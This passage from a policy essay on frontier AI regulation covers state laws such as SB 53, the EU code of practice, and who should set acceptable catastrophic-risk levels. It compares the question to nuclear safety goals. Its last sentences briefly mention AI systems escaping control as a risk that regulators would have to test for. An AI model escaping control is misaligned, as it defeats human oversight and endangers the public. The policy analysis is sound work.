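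Some opponents also worry that each state will write different rules. The three state laws give this argument limited support so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that reports within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The argument will become much stronger if California limits how companies use their computing power and other states don't. Congress could replace the state rules with a federal law.

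### Who may set acceptable risk

Even a perfect test of a model would not settle how much danger the public should have to accept. SB 53 only partly answers this question, by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability, so each company decides what chance of a catastrophe is low enough. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Ansari cites a critic who objects that this leaves crucial decisions about risk to private companies.

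The objection is strong because the people who would suffer from a disaster are mostly not the company's customers or shareholders and have not agreed to the risk. When companies decide separately, nobody chooses or controls the total risk, even if each company considers its own share responsible. If five developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 5%.

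Choosing an acceptable probability is a political decision, since it means weighing some people's deaths against other people's benefits. Newsom's recommendations reflect this view in calling for the state, rather than the companies, to set the standards. Microsoft accepts that some capabilities may become too consequential to leave to "unilateral private decision-making".

Leaving the decision to politicians has drawbacks too. They may ignore a remote disaster until after the next election, or restrict a useful technology because of one frightening news story. They also know less about the technology than its developers do. One answer is for elected legislators to set the acceptable level of danger, a specialist agency to turn it into tests and triggers, and each developer to show that it meets them. The agency could publish hazard levels with safeguards for each, much as the NIH did for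 recombinant DNA, and change the tests without going back to the legislature.

Governments have put numbers on acceptable risk before. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying promptly in an accident. Appointed commissioners chose that figure, but they did so in public, where people could dispute it. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets the goal from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems escaping control, so an agency that adopted such a goal for AI would still have to enforce it through capability tests and required safeguards.
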